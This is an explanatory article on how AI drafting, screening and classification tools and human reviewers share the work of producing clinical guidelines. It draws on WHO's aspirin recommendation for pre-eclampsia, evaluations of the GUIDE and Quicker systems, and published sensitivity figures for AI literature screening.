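# Division of labour between AI systems and human reviewers in approving clinical guidance

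## Clinical guidance and the work of producing it

Clinical guidance is published or installed content that tells clinicians what to do, such as which drug to give, at what dose, and to which patients. It ranges from a national guideline backed by hundreds of pages of evidence to a pop-up warning in a prescribing system. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of it. AI systems now draft some of the text, sort studies and proposed changes, and run tests, while people or committees are still expected to approve the result. Whether this division of labour is sensible depends on what each part of the work involves.

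### Kinds of guidance and who produces them

A guideline is a set of recommendations on a clinical topic that a panel makes from a review of the evidence. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the word broadly, for any of its products that contain recommendations for clinical practice or public health policy. National bodies write guidelines for their own countries, as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does for England. NICE expects professionals to use its recommendations together with their own judgement and discussion with the people they treat (NICE 2014, manual last updated October 2025). Medical societies write guidelines and opinions for their own specialties.

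Reference publishers condense all this into short articles that clinicians can read in the few minutes between patients. A knowledge base is a maintained store of such content that clinicians read or software uses. Hospitals write local protocols and order sets (ready-made lists of orders for a common situation). Decision-support rules express clinical advice as logic that software can run on a patient's record.

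The same clinical question can appear in all of these forms. One example is whether women at risk of pre-eclampsia should take aspirin. Pre-eclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy, marked by high blood pressure, that can damage the mother's liver, kidneys and brain and can kill her or the baby. WHO (2021) recommends 75 mg a day for women at moderate or high risk. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 81 mg a day after 12 weeks for women at high risk, according to the Aspirin Foundation's *Disease prevention guidelines aspirin and pregnancy*. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, cites a 2018 opinion from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the same review of trials that WHO used. Skyscape, a publisher of medical reference apps, carries an evidence summary that also cites that review, and decision-support rules link to the summary. Guidance from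 several producers therefore relies on the same review, and a mistake in it could reach clinicians by several routes at once.

### One question, from PICO to publication

A steering group of 14 outside experts and stakeholders advises WHO on which of its recommendations on pregnancy and birth most need updating. In 2019, for example, the group chose the 2011 recommendation on aspirin because new evidence had appeared.

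WHO staff then wrote the question in PICO form, which names a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. They asked whether, for women at risk of pre-eclampsia (population), antiplatelet agents such as aspirin (intervention), compared with placebo or no antiplatelet agent (comparator), improve outcomes for mothers and babies (outcome). Defining the question this way determines in advance which studies are eligible. Even a good trial of aspirin after heart attacks would be excluded because it studied a different population.

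The next steps are searching and screening. Reviewers turn the PICO question into database queries, read the titles and abstracts that come back, read the full text of the likely studies, and decide whether to include each one. For aspirin, WHO had an existing review updated with support from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. The updated review included 77 randomised trials with 40,249 women. The trials varied widely in size, with nine supplying 80% of the women and 34 having fewer than 100 women each.

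Data extraction means copying the numbers out of each trial so that reviewers can pool them. Across 60 trials, 1,424 of 18,567 women on antiplatelet agents (7.7%) developed pre-eclampsia, as did 1,713 of 18,304 (9.4%) in the comparison groups. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.82, or a risk 18% lower. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone might have moved the estimate, runs from 0.77 to 0.88.

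Reviewers also assess the risk of bias, meaning the chance that the way a trial was run pushed its result in one direction. In 17 of the aspirin trials, the comparison group received no placebo. Women and doctors in those trials could know who was on the drug, and that knowledge can affect the care women seek, the care doctors give and the diagnoses doctors record.

Risk of bias is one input to GRADE, the standard method for rating how certain a body of evidence is and how strong a recommendation should be. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, for results that disagree with one another, for studies whose patients or treatments differ from those the guidance covers (indirectness), for too few participants or events (imprecision), and for signs that unfavourable trials went unpublished. The lower ratings are "moderate", "low"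 and "very low". A "very low" rating means the true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimate.

WHO's wording reflects these ratings. When certainty is high, it writes that antiplatelet agents "reduce" a risk, such as the risk of a baby dying before or soon after birth. For pre-eclampsia, where it rated certainty moderate, it writes that they "probably reduce" the risk. For eclampsia (seizures), where certainty is low, it writes that they "may make little or no difference".

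To turn this evidence into a recommendation, WHO invited 16 outside experts and stakeholders to join a panel, which met online over two days in November 2020 and weighed benefits and harms along with cost, fairness, feasibility and what women value. The trial results favoured aspirin in every risk group, including women at low risk, but did not by themselves settle who should be offered it. Among low-risk women, 4.6% of those in the comparison groups developed pre-eclampsia, compared with 3.9% of those on treatment, so doctors would have to treat 151 women to prevent one case. Among high-risk women, the figures were 15.7% and 13.1%, so doctors would have to treat 39. The panel left low-risk women out of its recommendation on grounds of harm, resources and equity.

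Choosing the dose took even more judgement. Doses of 75 mg and above cut the risk of pre-eclampsia by 31%, and lower doses cut it by 10%. This might favour a higher dose, but there was also a small apparent increase in heavy bleeding after birth (risk ratio 1.06, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.12) and a worry that more aspirin would cause more bleeding. The panel asked for evidence comparing bleeding at 75 mg and 150 mg, but there was none. It chose 75 mg and listed the comparison as a research priority. Cost was a minor consideration because twenty weeks of 75 mg tablets came to about two dollars at 2015 supplier prices.

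The panel agreed without opposition on two recommendations, one on whom to treat and one on when to start. One member was also an author of the Cochrane review, but WHO recorded this and judged that it would not affect her objectivity. WHO then consulted five experts from outside the panel, who checked the document for factual errors and clarity but could not change the recommendations. After their review, WHO gave the guideline executive clearance for publication. NICE consults more widely than WHO and publishes its responses to stakeholders' comments.

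Even with that many readers, the published numbers contain an apparent error. On bleeding before birth, WHO printed 534 cases among 15,308 women on antiplatelet agents and 206 among 15,205 in the comparison groups, beside a risk ratio of 1.04. Those counts give a ratio of about 2.6. A comparison count near 510 would fit the printed ratio, so the 206 is probably the mistake. Three WHO staff had revised the summaries and double-checked the evidence tables, and the draft had gone to the panel and the outside experts. The mistake does not seem to have changed the advice, since the surrounding text describes at most a slight increase. Still, a comparison of AI with human review should allow for such mistakes in the human process.

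### Why producers turn to AI

Between 2019 and 2021, six groups of people worked on two WHO recommendations about the use of a cheap and familiar drug for pre-eclampsia. The previous version had been in place for ten years. WHO plans to issue its next guideline on pre-eclampsia in the last quarter of 2027. If it does, the newest trial in the review behind the current advice, which dates from 2018, will be nine years old by then.

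Old advice can still be correct. BIGG-REC, a database of guideline recommendations, marks the aspirin recommendation as "maintained" and lists it in WHO's 2025 compilation on maternal health. But someone has to read the new studies to find out whether anything has changed, and aspirin is a small part of that work. WHO lists more than 60 guidelines that it plans to write or update in 2026 and 2027.

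*Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline Development and Implementation* (Chehab, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how guideline developers struggle to keep reviews and recommendations current as new research arrives fast and clinical practice grows more complex. AI tools could save staff time by writing search queries, removing duplicate records, screening abstracts, extracting data and making a first assessment of bias, though no tool yet supports every step well. Chehab and colleagues cite a team that used AI tools to complete a systematic review in 61 person-hours, or nine working days. The review started with 1,381 search results and included eight papers.

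The 61 hours are good evidence of speed, but the review covered only eight papers, compared with the 77 trials on aspirin. More importantly, as Chehab and colleagues point out, the team did not have human reviewers validate the precision of each step, so we know little about how many relevant studies the tools missed or how many numbers they copied wrongly.

### What a language model does, and how it errs

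Some tools in this field only sort items. The newer ones are mostly language models, which are AI systems trained on text to generate text. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. Further training makes the output follow instructions. When given a request, the model produces a likely next piece of text, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Many products also fetch documents and add them to the request for the model to draw on, but this does not guarantee that the output matches the documents.

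This procedure directly produces plausible wording. The tools are useful because plausible wording is usually also true. When it isn't, four kinds of problem matter for clinical guidance, and the aspirin question provides a hypothetical example of each.

The best-known error models make is inventing facts. Chehab and colleagues define hallucinations as errors in which a model generates inaccurate or fabricated information, and warn that even a slight misstep can lead to inappropriate treatment, but they don't report how often this happens. The passage on dose, for example, would normally cite a trial comparing the doses. The WHO panel asked for that evidence and was told it did not exist, but a model drafting the passage might invent a trial with plausible authors and a plausible result.

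Omissions are harder to spot because there is nothing on the page to check. A summary could drop the advice to counsel women about bleeding and still give the dose, the risk groups and the starting date correctly.

Some wrong numbers are copying errors, which people also make. Others are correct numbers attached to the wrong thing. For example, a risk ratio of 0.82 may appear as "an 82% reduction", or the figure for high-risk women may appear in a sentence about everyone.

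Fluent writing can hide all three problems. A tired human author often leaves traces, such as a clumsy join or a gap marked "check this", but a model's mistaken paragraph reads much like its correct ones. Improving the fluency of a sentence can also introduce an error. If a model shortens "probably reduces" to "reduces", the sentence reads better but now expresses high rather than moderate certainty, without anyone having decided to make that change. Readers prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, are less likely to notice.

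### Four tasks and three kinds of check

Producing clinical guidance involves several different tasks, and whether AI should do the work is a separate question for each. Drafting is producing new text or logic, such as a PICO question, an evidence summary or a rule. Classification is assigning an item to a category, such as marking a study "include" or a proposed change "high risk". Testing is running content against cases whose right answer is known. For example, a tester might give a decision-support rule the record of a woman with chronic hypertension at 14 weeks of pregnancy and check whether the reminder about aspirin appears. Approval is the decision to release the content for use. A system might be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a bad draft can still be corrected but a study wrongly excluded at screening may never be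 looked at again.

People also use "checking" for three different things. Verification is checking a statement against its source. If a paragraph recommends aspirin and cites a risk ratio of 0.82, the verifier confirms that the source gives that figure. Review is judging whether the paragraph is correct, complete and suitable. A paragraph whose statements all pass verification can still fail review, for example because it omits the risk of bleeding. Approval is an authorised person's decision that the paragraph may go out to clinicians, and sign-off is the record of that decision.

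Verification, review and approval are easily confused. WHO describes sending its draft to both the panel and the outside experts for "final review and approval", although the outside experts could not alter a recommendation. NICE's *Finalising and publishing the guideline recommendations* distinguishes them more clearly. A group of directors and senior staff approves recommendations for publication on behalf of the Board, using a report in which quality-assurance staff set out, among other things, whether the recommendations are consistent with the evidence and whether the developers followed the agreed methods. The directors can question the development team, but the procedure does not require them to read any trial reports, so their approval relies on other people's verification and review. Stakeholders who commented on the draft may then receive the final text two weeks before publication,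 when they can still report substantive errors but can no longer comment on the recommendations.

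## Giving AI the first draft of a guideline

A conventional guideline needs 5 to 15 systematic reviews. The process takes more than 60 weeks on average and costs more than $140,000, according to MDedge's *Large Language Models Cut Time, Cost of Guideline Development*, which reports on a pilot study by the American Gastroenterological Association. Developers who want to reduce the time and cost have to choose which parts of the draft to give to AI.

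### The usual rule for dividing the work

The usual rule is that AI does the high-volume work that follows set procedures, while people decide on scope and values and make the final judgement. Chehab and colleagues favour automating time-consuming tasks that are not inherently complex, so that guideline developers can spend their time on harder ones. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) worked out the rule step by step for a drafting system of the same name. They asked ten experts in ophthalmology, evidence-based medicine and medical AI to agree on a division of labour over three rounds of anonymous feedback.

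For each step, the experts chose between constant human involvement and review on alert, in which AI does the work and a person steps in only when a preset signal suggests a problem. They chose review on alert for searching, screening and data extraction, where they thought AI was generally reliable. They wanted people constantly involved in framing the PICO question, rating and weighing the evidence, and wording the recommendation.

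Several steps don't fit clearly on either side of the rule. Under the rule, people choose a guideline's questions, because that is a matter of scope. Yet Chehab and colleagues describe a study in which a language model proposed 22 relevant questions for a guideline, 11 of which the panel had not suggested. The panel still decided which questions to pursue, but the model improved the list it chose from, and the panel made four of those 11 new questions a priority.

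A model may do poorly at a task that seems simple to a person. Assessing risk of bias often depends on something the trial report leaves out, even though reviewers fill in a published form with fixed questions. Searching involves a less obvious decision about how wide a search is worth reading. Copying numbers out of trial reports is among the most procedural parts of the work, but it was a weak point for both GUIDE and Quicker, another drafting system.

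### How GUIDE produces a draft

GUIDE consists of agents, which are language models that each have instructions for one job. From the search to the rating of the evidence, two agents do each job separately, one running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the other on DeepSeek-R1. A "reviewer" agent, which also runs on GPT-4.1, compares their outputs and calls in an expert when they differ. Despite its name, this agent does not review the draft's content.

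Work begins with a clinical question. An agent drafts the PICO, which an expert must check and amend. The agent then drafts a protocol that sets out which studies are eligible and how to combine them, and the expert checks that too.

The paired search agents then write queries for PubMed and Scopus, two large databases of research papers. The reviewer agent calls an expert if the number of records the two searches return differs by more than 30%, or if their Jaccard coefficient is below 0.5. This coefficient measures overlap by dividing the number of records that both searches found by the number that either found. For example, if two searches on aspirin each returned 1,000 records, with 600 in common, they would have found 1,400 different records in total. The coefficient would be 0.43, so the agent would call an expert. GUIDE then merges the two sets, keeping papers that only one search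 found.

GUIDE first screens titles and abstracts, keeping every record that either agent would include. It then screens the full texts, keeping those that both agents would include, and an expert settles disagreements. Both agents also extract the data, and an expert checks the original paper whenever their values differ. Clinicians then judge whether the trials are similar enough to pool, and ordinary statistical software does the calculations.

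The paired agents also rate each body of evidence using GRADE. The experts had wanted humans to be constantly involved in rating evidence, but in the workflow as built, an expert adjudicates when the two agents' ratings differ. Experts can override any other rating if they choose to look at it.

A simulated committee drafts the recommendation. Experts pick its members from eight roles, such as health economist, biostatistician and patient representative, and each member is GPT-4.1 with different instructions. The members write separate assessments. An AI chair then looks for agreement and starts another round if there is too little. Experts can watch and give instructions between rounds. The draft then goes to a human panel, which makes the final decision.

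Under this design, the system selects what to show an expert during screening and extraction mostly by whether two models disagree. If both models reject a relevant study based on its abstract, the system will probably not show it to anyone.

### Tests against published guidelines

Lin and colleagues first tested GUIDE on 12 datasets from four NICE guidelines on eye disease. Each dataset covers one review question, from its PICO to NICE's recommendation. A senior specialist worked with the system on each dataset. The team started every step from NICE's materials instead of GUIDE's previous output, so a mistake at one step could not affect the next. They counted a result as correct if it matched NICE's.

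GUIDE found 25,744 records, cut them to 1,369 after reading titles and abstracts, and included 135 studies. On average, it included 88.9% of the studies that NICE had included. Its certainty ratings matched NICE's 86.1% of the time. Of its draft recommendations, 91.7% agreed with NICE's at least in direction, and 83.3% were "exactly consistent", also matching on the patients and the treatment. If each question produced one recommendation, these percentages represent 10 exact matches, one partial match and one failure. Each question took an average of 162 minutes, including 47 minutes of expert time.

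At the full-text stage, the two agents disagreed on 22 articles, which triggered alerts to experts, and the experts' decisions matched NICE's on 21 of them. Such alerts were rare, as the 22 articles were only 1.6% of the 1,369 records that went forward to full-text screening. Lin and colleagues give the figure as 16.3%, but that is 22 divided by the 135 studies finally included. About 15% of the studies GUIDE included, or roughly 20 of the 135, were not in NICE's set. An expert's ruling can account for at most one of them, and the rest were included because both models agreed to include them. NICE's reviewers may have been wrong about some of these studies, but disagreement between the models was still a poor guide to where GUIDE and NICE would differ.

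The models could also have seen the answers in training, because NICE had published these guidelines before the models came out. Lin and colleagues therefore ran six more questions from guidelines that NICE published between April 2025 and March 2026, this time passing each step's output on to the next. GUIDE included 87.8% of NICE's studies, and all six drafts pointed in the same direction as NICE's recommendations, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the earlier results. Six questions are very few for measuring reliability, though, since a system that agreed with NICE only 60% of the time would match it on all six about one time in twenty.

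### Taking away the experts and the second model

The team ran an ablation experiment to test what the human and AI checks contributed. They removed the experts, the reviewer agent and the second agent in each pair, leaving a single GPT-4.1 agent at each step.

| Measure on the 12 eye datasets | Full system | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's studies that the system included | 88.9% | 79.8% |
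| Included studies that were in NICE's set | 84.6% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy of data extraction | 98.0% | 85.3% |
| Agreement with NICE on risk of bias | 82.8% | 69.5% |
| Agreement with NICE on overall certainty | 86.1% | 68.8% |
| Recommendations "exactly consistent" with NICE's | 83.3% | 50.0% |

Agreement on risk of bias probably fell because the agent and the experts judged allocation concealment differently. This item on the form asks whether the people enrolling patients were kept from knowing which treatment came next. Trials often use sealed envelopes for this, but a careful reader also checks how the investigators prepared and handled them. The agent tended to rate a trial "low risk" because the word "sealed" appeared in the report. Experts noticed that the other details were missing and treated the gap as a possible source of bias.

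Lin and colleagues conclude that collaboration between people and AI is critical in the steps that need the most judgement. Their ablation supports a weaker claim. It removed the experts, the reviewer agent and the second model together, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from removing the experts.

The recommendation figures are even weaker evidence for human judgement. No human expert took part in the final deliberation in these retrospective tests, because the team feared that the experts would remember what NICE had decided. Both versions also started the recommendation step from NICE's evidence. Human deliberation therefore cannot explain the fall from 83.3% to 50.0%. A more likely explanation is that a single agent drafts less well than a simulated committee, even one whose members all run on the same model.

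Newer models have overtaken GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, but Lin and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with one. A current model might lose much less when working alone, which would strengthen the case for wider delegation.

### Missing numbers that raised no alert

In the full system, experts checked 22.7% of the extraction tasks on the eye datasets, and most of what they checked was numerical. In all the remaining errors, 2.0% of the total, GUIDE had left out numbers that were in the trial reports.

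The reviewer agent could not catch these omissions because its designers had set it to flag only mismatches. If one agent recorded a risk ratio of 0.82 and the other 0.28, an expert would look at the trial. But if both agents overlooked the trial's figures on bleeding, there would be no mismatch to flag. Flagging every blank cell would help, but it would also send experts to many cells that are blank because the investigators never measured the outcome.

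The error rate was far higher than 2% on the next set of questions, which Lin and colleagues took from NICE guidelines in cardiology, endocrinology, gastroenterology and respiratory medicine. Across these 20 datasets and 177 included studies, extraction accuracy was 81.1%, and the other 18.9% were omissions. Accuracy was 89.9% for text and 78.8% for numbers. Even with a specialist working alongside it, GUIDE extracted data less accurately on these datasets than the single unsupervised agent had on the eye datasets (85.3%).

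The paper describes performance across the specialties as robust. That is fair for screening, where GUIDE again included 88.8% of NICE's studies, and for draft recommendations, where 90.0% agreed with NICE's. But the missing numbers could hardly have affected the recommendations, because the team gave the simulated committee NICE's own evidence. In normal use, the committee would receive whatever GUIDE had extracted. Only the six later questions tested this, and the team did not report extraction accuracy for them, explaining that changes in the pool of evidence made intermediate results hard to compare with NICE's.

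Missing numbers are a particular problem when AI drafts a guideline and people decide whether to approve it. A panel that receives a tidy evidence table will debate the figures in it, but it cannot tell that a fifth of the data may be missing unless someone checks the trial reports. Even a careful decision may then rest on incomplete evidence.

### A live test on cataract surgery

In cataract surgery, the surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. A standard lens gives clear vision at one distance, so patients usually need glasses for reading. A multifocal lens focuses at several distances, but it can cause halos and glare around lights. In 2017 NICE advised surgeons not to offer multifocal lenses, and later marked the question for updating. Lin and colleagues had two groups update the advice in parallel, one with GUIDE and one without.

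Two specialists, each with over twenty years' experience, worked with GUIDE, and their contributions show how much judgement supposedly procedural steps can require. The draft PICO included a newer type of lens, with extended depth of focus, but left out costs, which the specialists added. The first search returned 9,740 records, and the total fell to 1,111 when the specialists restricted the search to randomised trials and systematic reviews, as NICE had done. Later they settled disagreements between the agents about the eligibility of six studies, the handling of dropouts in seven trials, and how directly the evidence applied in six of 291 ratings.

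With GUIDE, the whole process took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of expert time. The group without GUIDE took 23 days, but comparing the two figures somewhat exaggerates the difference because the 192 minutes are working time and the 23 days are elapsed time. A closer comparison is the 138 hours that the human-only group recorded before its committee met: 54 on screening, 76 on extracting and pooling data, and eight on rating the evidence. With GUIDE, screening took 55 minutes and extraction took 38. The saving is large even if the timings somewhat favour GUIDE.

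GUIDE also did well at finding studies. Its list of 27 reports contained all 25 that the human-only group included, plus two studies that the human reviewers had read and rejected.

They had good reasons. One paper named one model of lens in its title and a different manufacturer's model in its methods section, so the reviewers could not tell which lens the patients had received. The other study had not randomly assigned patients to the comparison with standard lenses. GUIDE's summary states this, but its evidence tables count the study among randomised trials when comparing multifocal with standard lenses. The experts had excluded all six studies on which the agents disagreed, so neither of these two was among them, and the agents had apparently agreed to include both.

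The ratings had a similar problem. Both groups pooled the same two trials on whether people are less likely to need glasses with multifocal lenses than with monovision, in which the surgeon sets one eye for distance and the other for near. Both obtained a risk ratio of 0.40, but the human-only group's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 0.53, while GUIDE's ran from 0.06 to 2.59. The groups probably used different statistical methods, some of which give very wide intervals when there are only two trials. GUIDE's interval allows for anything from a 94% reduction in risk to more than a doubling, yet GUIDE rated imprecision as "not serious" and certainty as "moderate". Lin and colleagues report that the paired agents agreed on every imprecision rating in this update, so none of those ratings prompted an expert to look.

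None of this seems to have changed the advice. GUIDE's draft said to "consider" multifocal lenses for people who want to depend less on glasses, after discussing halos, glare, cost and the person's daily activities. The human-only group also chose "consider", for people with suitable eyes who strongly value seeing without glasses. It added that no lens can guarantee that a person won't need glasses or have visual symptoms.

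In GUIDE's analysis, people with multifocal lenses were about half as likely to need glasses (risk ratio 0.52) but about four times as likely to see halos (4.06). Deciding whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and for whom, takes judgement as well as evidence, and the two groups gave the decision to very different committees. The human-only committee had eight members: a chair, four cataract specialists, a representative of healthcare providers, a commissioner of services and a lay member. It deliberated over three days. GUIDE's committee also had eight members, but only the two specialists were people, and the other six, including the chair, the commissioner and the patient, were simulated.

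A simulated patient can list the usual concerns about halos, but it has never driven at night with them, so it can't report from experience something that the literature has missed. The six simulated members also run on the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six people with separate careers and interests. Using simulated members instead of people accounts for part of the time saved. A producer that used GUIDE for the draft and then convened a full human committee, as the system's design intends, would have to add the committee's days to the 192 minutes.

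### What the blinded ratings can show

Fifteen senior cataract doctors rated the 2017 advice and the two new versions from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had produced each. The average scores were 1.53 for the 2017 advice, 3.73 for the GUIDE version and 3.87 for the human-only version. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two new versions (P = 0.588) and called the outcomes comparable.

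That P value means that if doctors in general liked the versions equally well, a sample of this size would show a gap at least as large as the observed one about 59% of the time. The gap may also be unsurprising if there is a real difference, because 15 raters are too few to detect a moderate one, so the P value does not show that the versions are equally good.

To demonstrate equivalence, the team would have had to state in advance the largest gap they were prepared to ignore, then show that all plausible values for the true gap fell within it. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, treating the two sets of scores as independent, gives plausible values from about 1.0 point in favour of the human-only version to about 0.7 in favour of GUIDE's. This range includes a difference of about one point, which is not trivial on a five-point scale.

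Another of the paper's results shows that 15 doctors were too few to detect even a large difference. Two of them approved of the 2017 advice and 11 approved of the human-only version, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both groups had made the same point about the lens trials, writing in their evidence documents that a non-significant difference in small studies does not establish equivalence.

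The ratings do support the more modest conclusion that experienced doctors found GUIDE's wording acceptable and scored it well above the 2017 advice. The comparison was undemanding, since NICE had already marked the old advice for reconsideration. A doctor who rates a recommendation also doesn't check the evidence tables behind it, so a high score is weak evidence that the numbers were right.

### Quicker and the quality of the evidence behind a draft

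Quicker, an earlier system, also covers the whole route from clinical question to draft recommendation. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026) examines its developers' published results, in which Quicker and one human reviewer produced a recommendation in 20 to 40 minutes. Speed is attractive because guideline teams have so many records to screen. The teams whose guidelines were used to test Quicker had retrieved about 26,200 records and excluded 99.49% of them, leaving around 130.

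Quicker made errors in material that a panel would have to rely on. It extracted numerical data with only about 72% precision. Its risk-of-bias ratings agreed poorly with those of guideline panels, and it overlooked selective reporting, where investigators publish only some of the outcomes they measured. In one dataset, the basic version of its screening method found about 79% of the relevant studies. These results come mostly from GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Like GUIDE, Quicker had trouble with numbers and with information that trial reports leave out.

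Quicker also classified a small randomised trial as an observational study. In the traditional form of GRADE, observational evidence starts at "low" certainty, so a wrong label can lower the certainty of a trial's evidence by two levels before anyone has considered the trial's quality. A panel that trusted the label might then decide against recommending a useful treatment because of a clerical error in the draft.

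Zhang and Fu want systems like Quicker to separate statements about what studies show from choices about what to recommend. The system would supply information on benefits, harms, cost and fairness, and a human panel would decide what to recommend. They also propose targeted human checks on the evidence, and accept that these would use up some of the time saved. The 20 to 40 minutes is best understood as the time to produce a draft that still needs checking.

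### Recommending where a human panel stayed neutral

A model can also get most of the evidence right and still draft a guideline that human experts would not have approved. *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* (Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, a newer model than those in GUIDE or Quicker. A parastomal hernia is a bulge beside a stoma, an opening that surgeons make in the abdomen to let waste leave the body. The European Hernia Society published a guideline on these hernias in 2017, organised around nine questions.

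The researchers gave the model 52 clinical papers, chosen to match the society's evidence, together with GRADE and a standard instrument for appraising guidelines. They asked it to answer the same nine questions using only this material. They also gave it the society's guideline as a framework and told it not to simply replicate the conclusions. Two hernia surgeons then compared the answers.

The model's recommendations matched the society's where the evidence was fairly solid. Both recommended synthetic mesh to prevent a hernia when surgeons create a permanent colostomy, and both advised against repairing a hernia with stitches alone. This agreement is less impressive because the model had been given the society's answers.

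The disagreements are more informative, because the model departed from a text it had been given. They occurred mainly where the evidence was sparse and of very low quality. The society made no recommendation on whether patients with few or no symptoms should wait rather than have surgery. The model weakly recommended waiting, on the grounds that many of these hernias never cause trouble and many come back after repair. The society was neutral between keyhole and open surgery, while the model weakly favoured keyhole surgery for suitable patients in experienced centres. The model also strongly recommended against laying one type of collagen mesh over the repair, based on a single long-term series of patients in which recurrence was very high.

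Śmietański and colleagues classed most of these differences as "partial alignment", which seems lenient. Their scheme treats "for", "against" and "no recommendation" as separate directions, so a move from one to another should count as divergence.

The model's answers have some merit. A surgeon whose patient has a painless hernia must either operate or wait, and a neutral guideline doesn't help with that choice. A weak recommendation with stated reasons might be more useful, and Śmietański and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reasoning on waiting resembles what many clinicians already do. The strong recommendation against collagen mesh is harder to defend because it rests on one series of patients, and Śmietański and colleagues call it arguably too assertive.

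They attribute the pattern to a different threshold for acting on weak evidence. The model and the society worked from much the same studies and described them in similar terms, but the society required more evidence before it would tell surgeons what to do. How much evidence is enough depends on the harm that wrong advice could cause, what patients would accept and who answers for the result. The usual rule reserves these value judgements for people, but the model made them while drafting, because the task required a recommendation for each question and an instruction to use GRADE did not make it as cautious as the society.

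The experiment was a single conversation with one version of one model, so another run might have produced more neutral answers. A producer could also instruct a model to leave the recommendation blank whenever certainty is very low. Without such an instruction, a panel that receives a draft like this one needs reasons to remove the recommendation, whereas the society's panel, which had no draft from a model, needed reasons to write one.

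## Classifying studies, evidence and proposed changes

The label given to a study or proposed change determines who sees it next, although sorting looks like clerical work because the categories already exist and most items take seconds. A panel can strike out a drafted recommendation it dislikes, but it can't object to the exclusion of a trial it never sees because someone excluded it months earlier. Similarly, an edit marked "minor" may go live without a senior clinician reading it.

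### What a screening tool loses, and what it leaves to read

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a screening tool separates relevant records from irrelevant ones. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records that the tool keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it rejects. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because relevant records are rare. *Automation of literature screening using machine learning in medical evidence synthesis* reports that, on average, only 2.9% of the records a search retrieves end up in the review, so a tool that rejected every record would be right about 97% of the time.

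Tu, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, put the sensitivity of AI-assisted screening at 87.8% to 95.8% and its specificity at 44.2% to 80.9%. If a search returned 1,000 records, 30 of them relevant, the tool would miss about four relevant studies at the lower sensitivity and about one at the higher. It would also pass on 541 irrelevant records at the lower specificity and 185 at the higher, so people would still have to read roughly 210 to 570 records in total.

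Sensitivity gives every lost study equal weight, even though some losses affect a review's result more than others. In the aspirin review, dropping one of the many small trials would hardly change the pooled result, but dropping one of the few large ones could change it a good deal.

The ranges come from *Automated medical literature screening using artificial intelligence* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 15 studies and found an average sensitivity of 92.8% and specificity of 64.7%. The ranges are the 95% confidence intervals around those averages, so they don't show how much tools differ. In single studies, sensitivity ran from 48.4% to 100%, and a tool at the bottom of that range would miss 15 of the 30 relevant studies.

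The algorithms are also old. The studies in the review date from 2006 to 2021, and the most common method was the support vector machine, which learns to classify records from examples that people have labelled. The averages also come from the tools' most cautious settings. Developers can usually adjust how readily a tool rejects a record, and Feng and colleagues separately pooled results from settings that maximised precision, the share of kept records that are relevant. At these settings, sensitivity fell to 70.8% and specificity rose to 92.1%. In the example, people would have only 77 irrelevant records to read, but they would miss nine relevant studies. Feng and colleagues think screening should aim for a sensitivity above 95%, even if people have to read more records.

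### Language models as screeners

Language models need only the eligibility criteria to screen studies, not labelled examples. Oami, Okada and Nakada (2025), in *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, tested four models on five questions from a Japanese sepsis guideline. Human reviewers had screened 16,669 records and selected 41 studies. Using only titles and abstracts, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept all 41, Llama 3.3 70B missed two, and GPT-4o missed four. The published sensitivity for Gemini and Claude is 94% rather than 100%, probably because the usual method of pooling such results adjusts any count of zero misses. Gemini and Claude also left far more records to read than GPT-4o did.

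Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on Llama and Mistral models and found an average sensitivity of 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The prompts that best balanced sensitivity against precision kept only 72.2% of the relevant studies, so a team that chose its prompt this way would lose about eight of the 30 relevant studies.

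*Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* reports much better results for a tool built on GPT-4, which reached a sensitivity of 99.2% and a specificity of 83.6% on titles and abstracts. On full papers, the tool's specificity dropped to 47.4%, meaning it kept more than half of the papers that people had rejected.

Applied to the 1,000 records, the published averages give these results for the first stage of screening:

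| Tool | Relevant studies lost, of 30 | Irrelevant records left to read, of 970 |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithms, set for sensitivity | 2.2 | 342 |
| Older algorithms, set for precision | 8.8 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.6 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | 146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 194 |
| GPT-4 screening tool | 0.2 | 159 |
| Llama and Mistral, average of 515 prompts | 4.9 | 615 |

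The rows come from different reviews, so they are a poor guide to which tool is best. Newer models have replaced all of these and may well do better. But the trade-off between reading saved and sensitivity is unlikely to disappear, and a producer that compares tools by the reading they save could easily pick the wrong one. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Qwen 2.5 cut the most reading at the title and abstract stage but had the lowest sensitivity, at 77% to 89%. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a sensitivity of at least 90% in every review.

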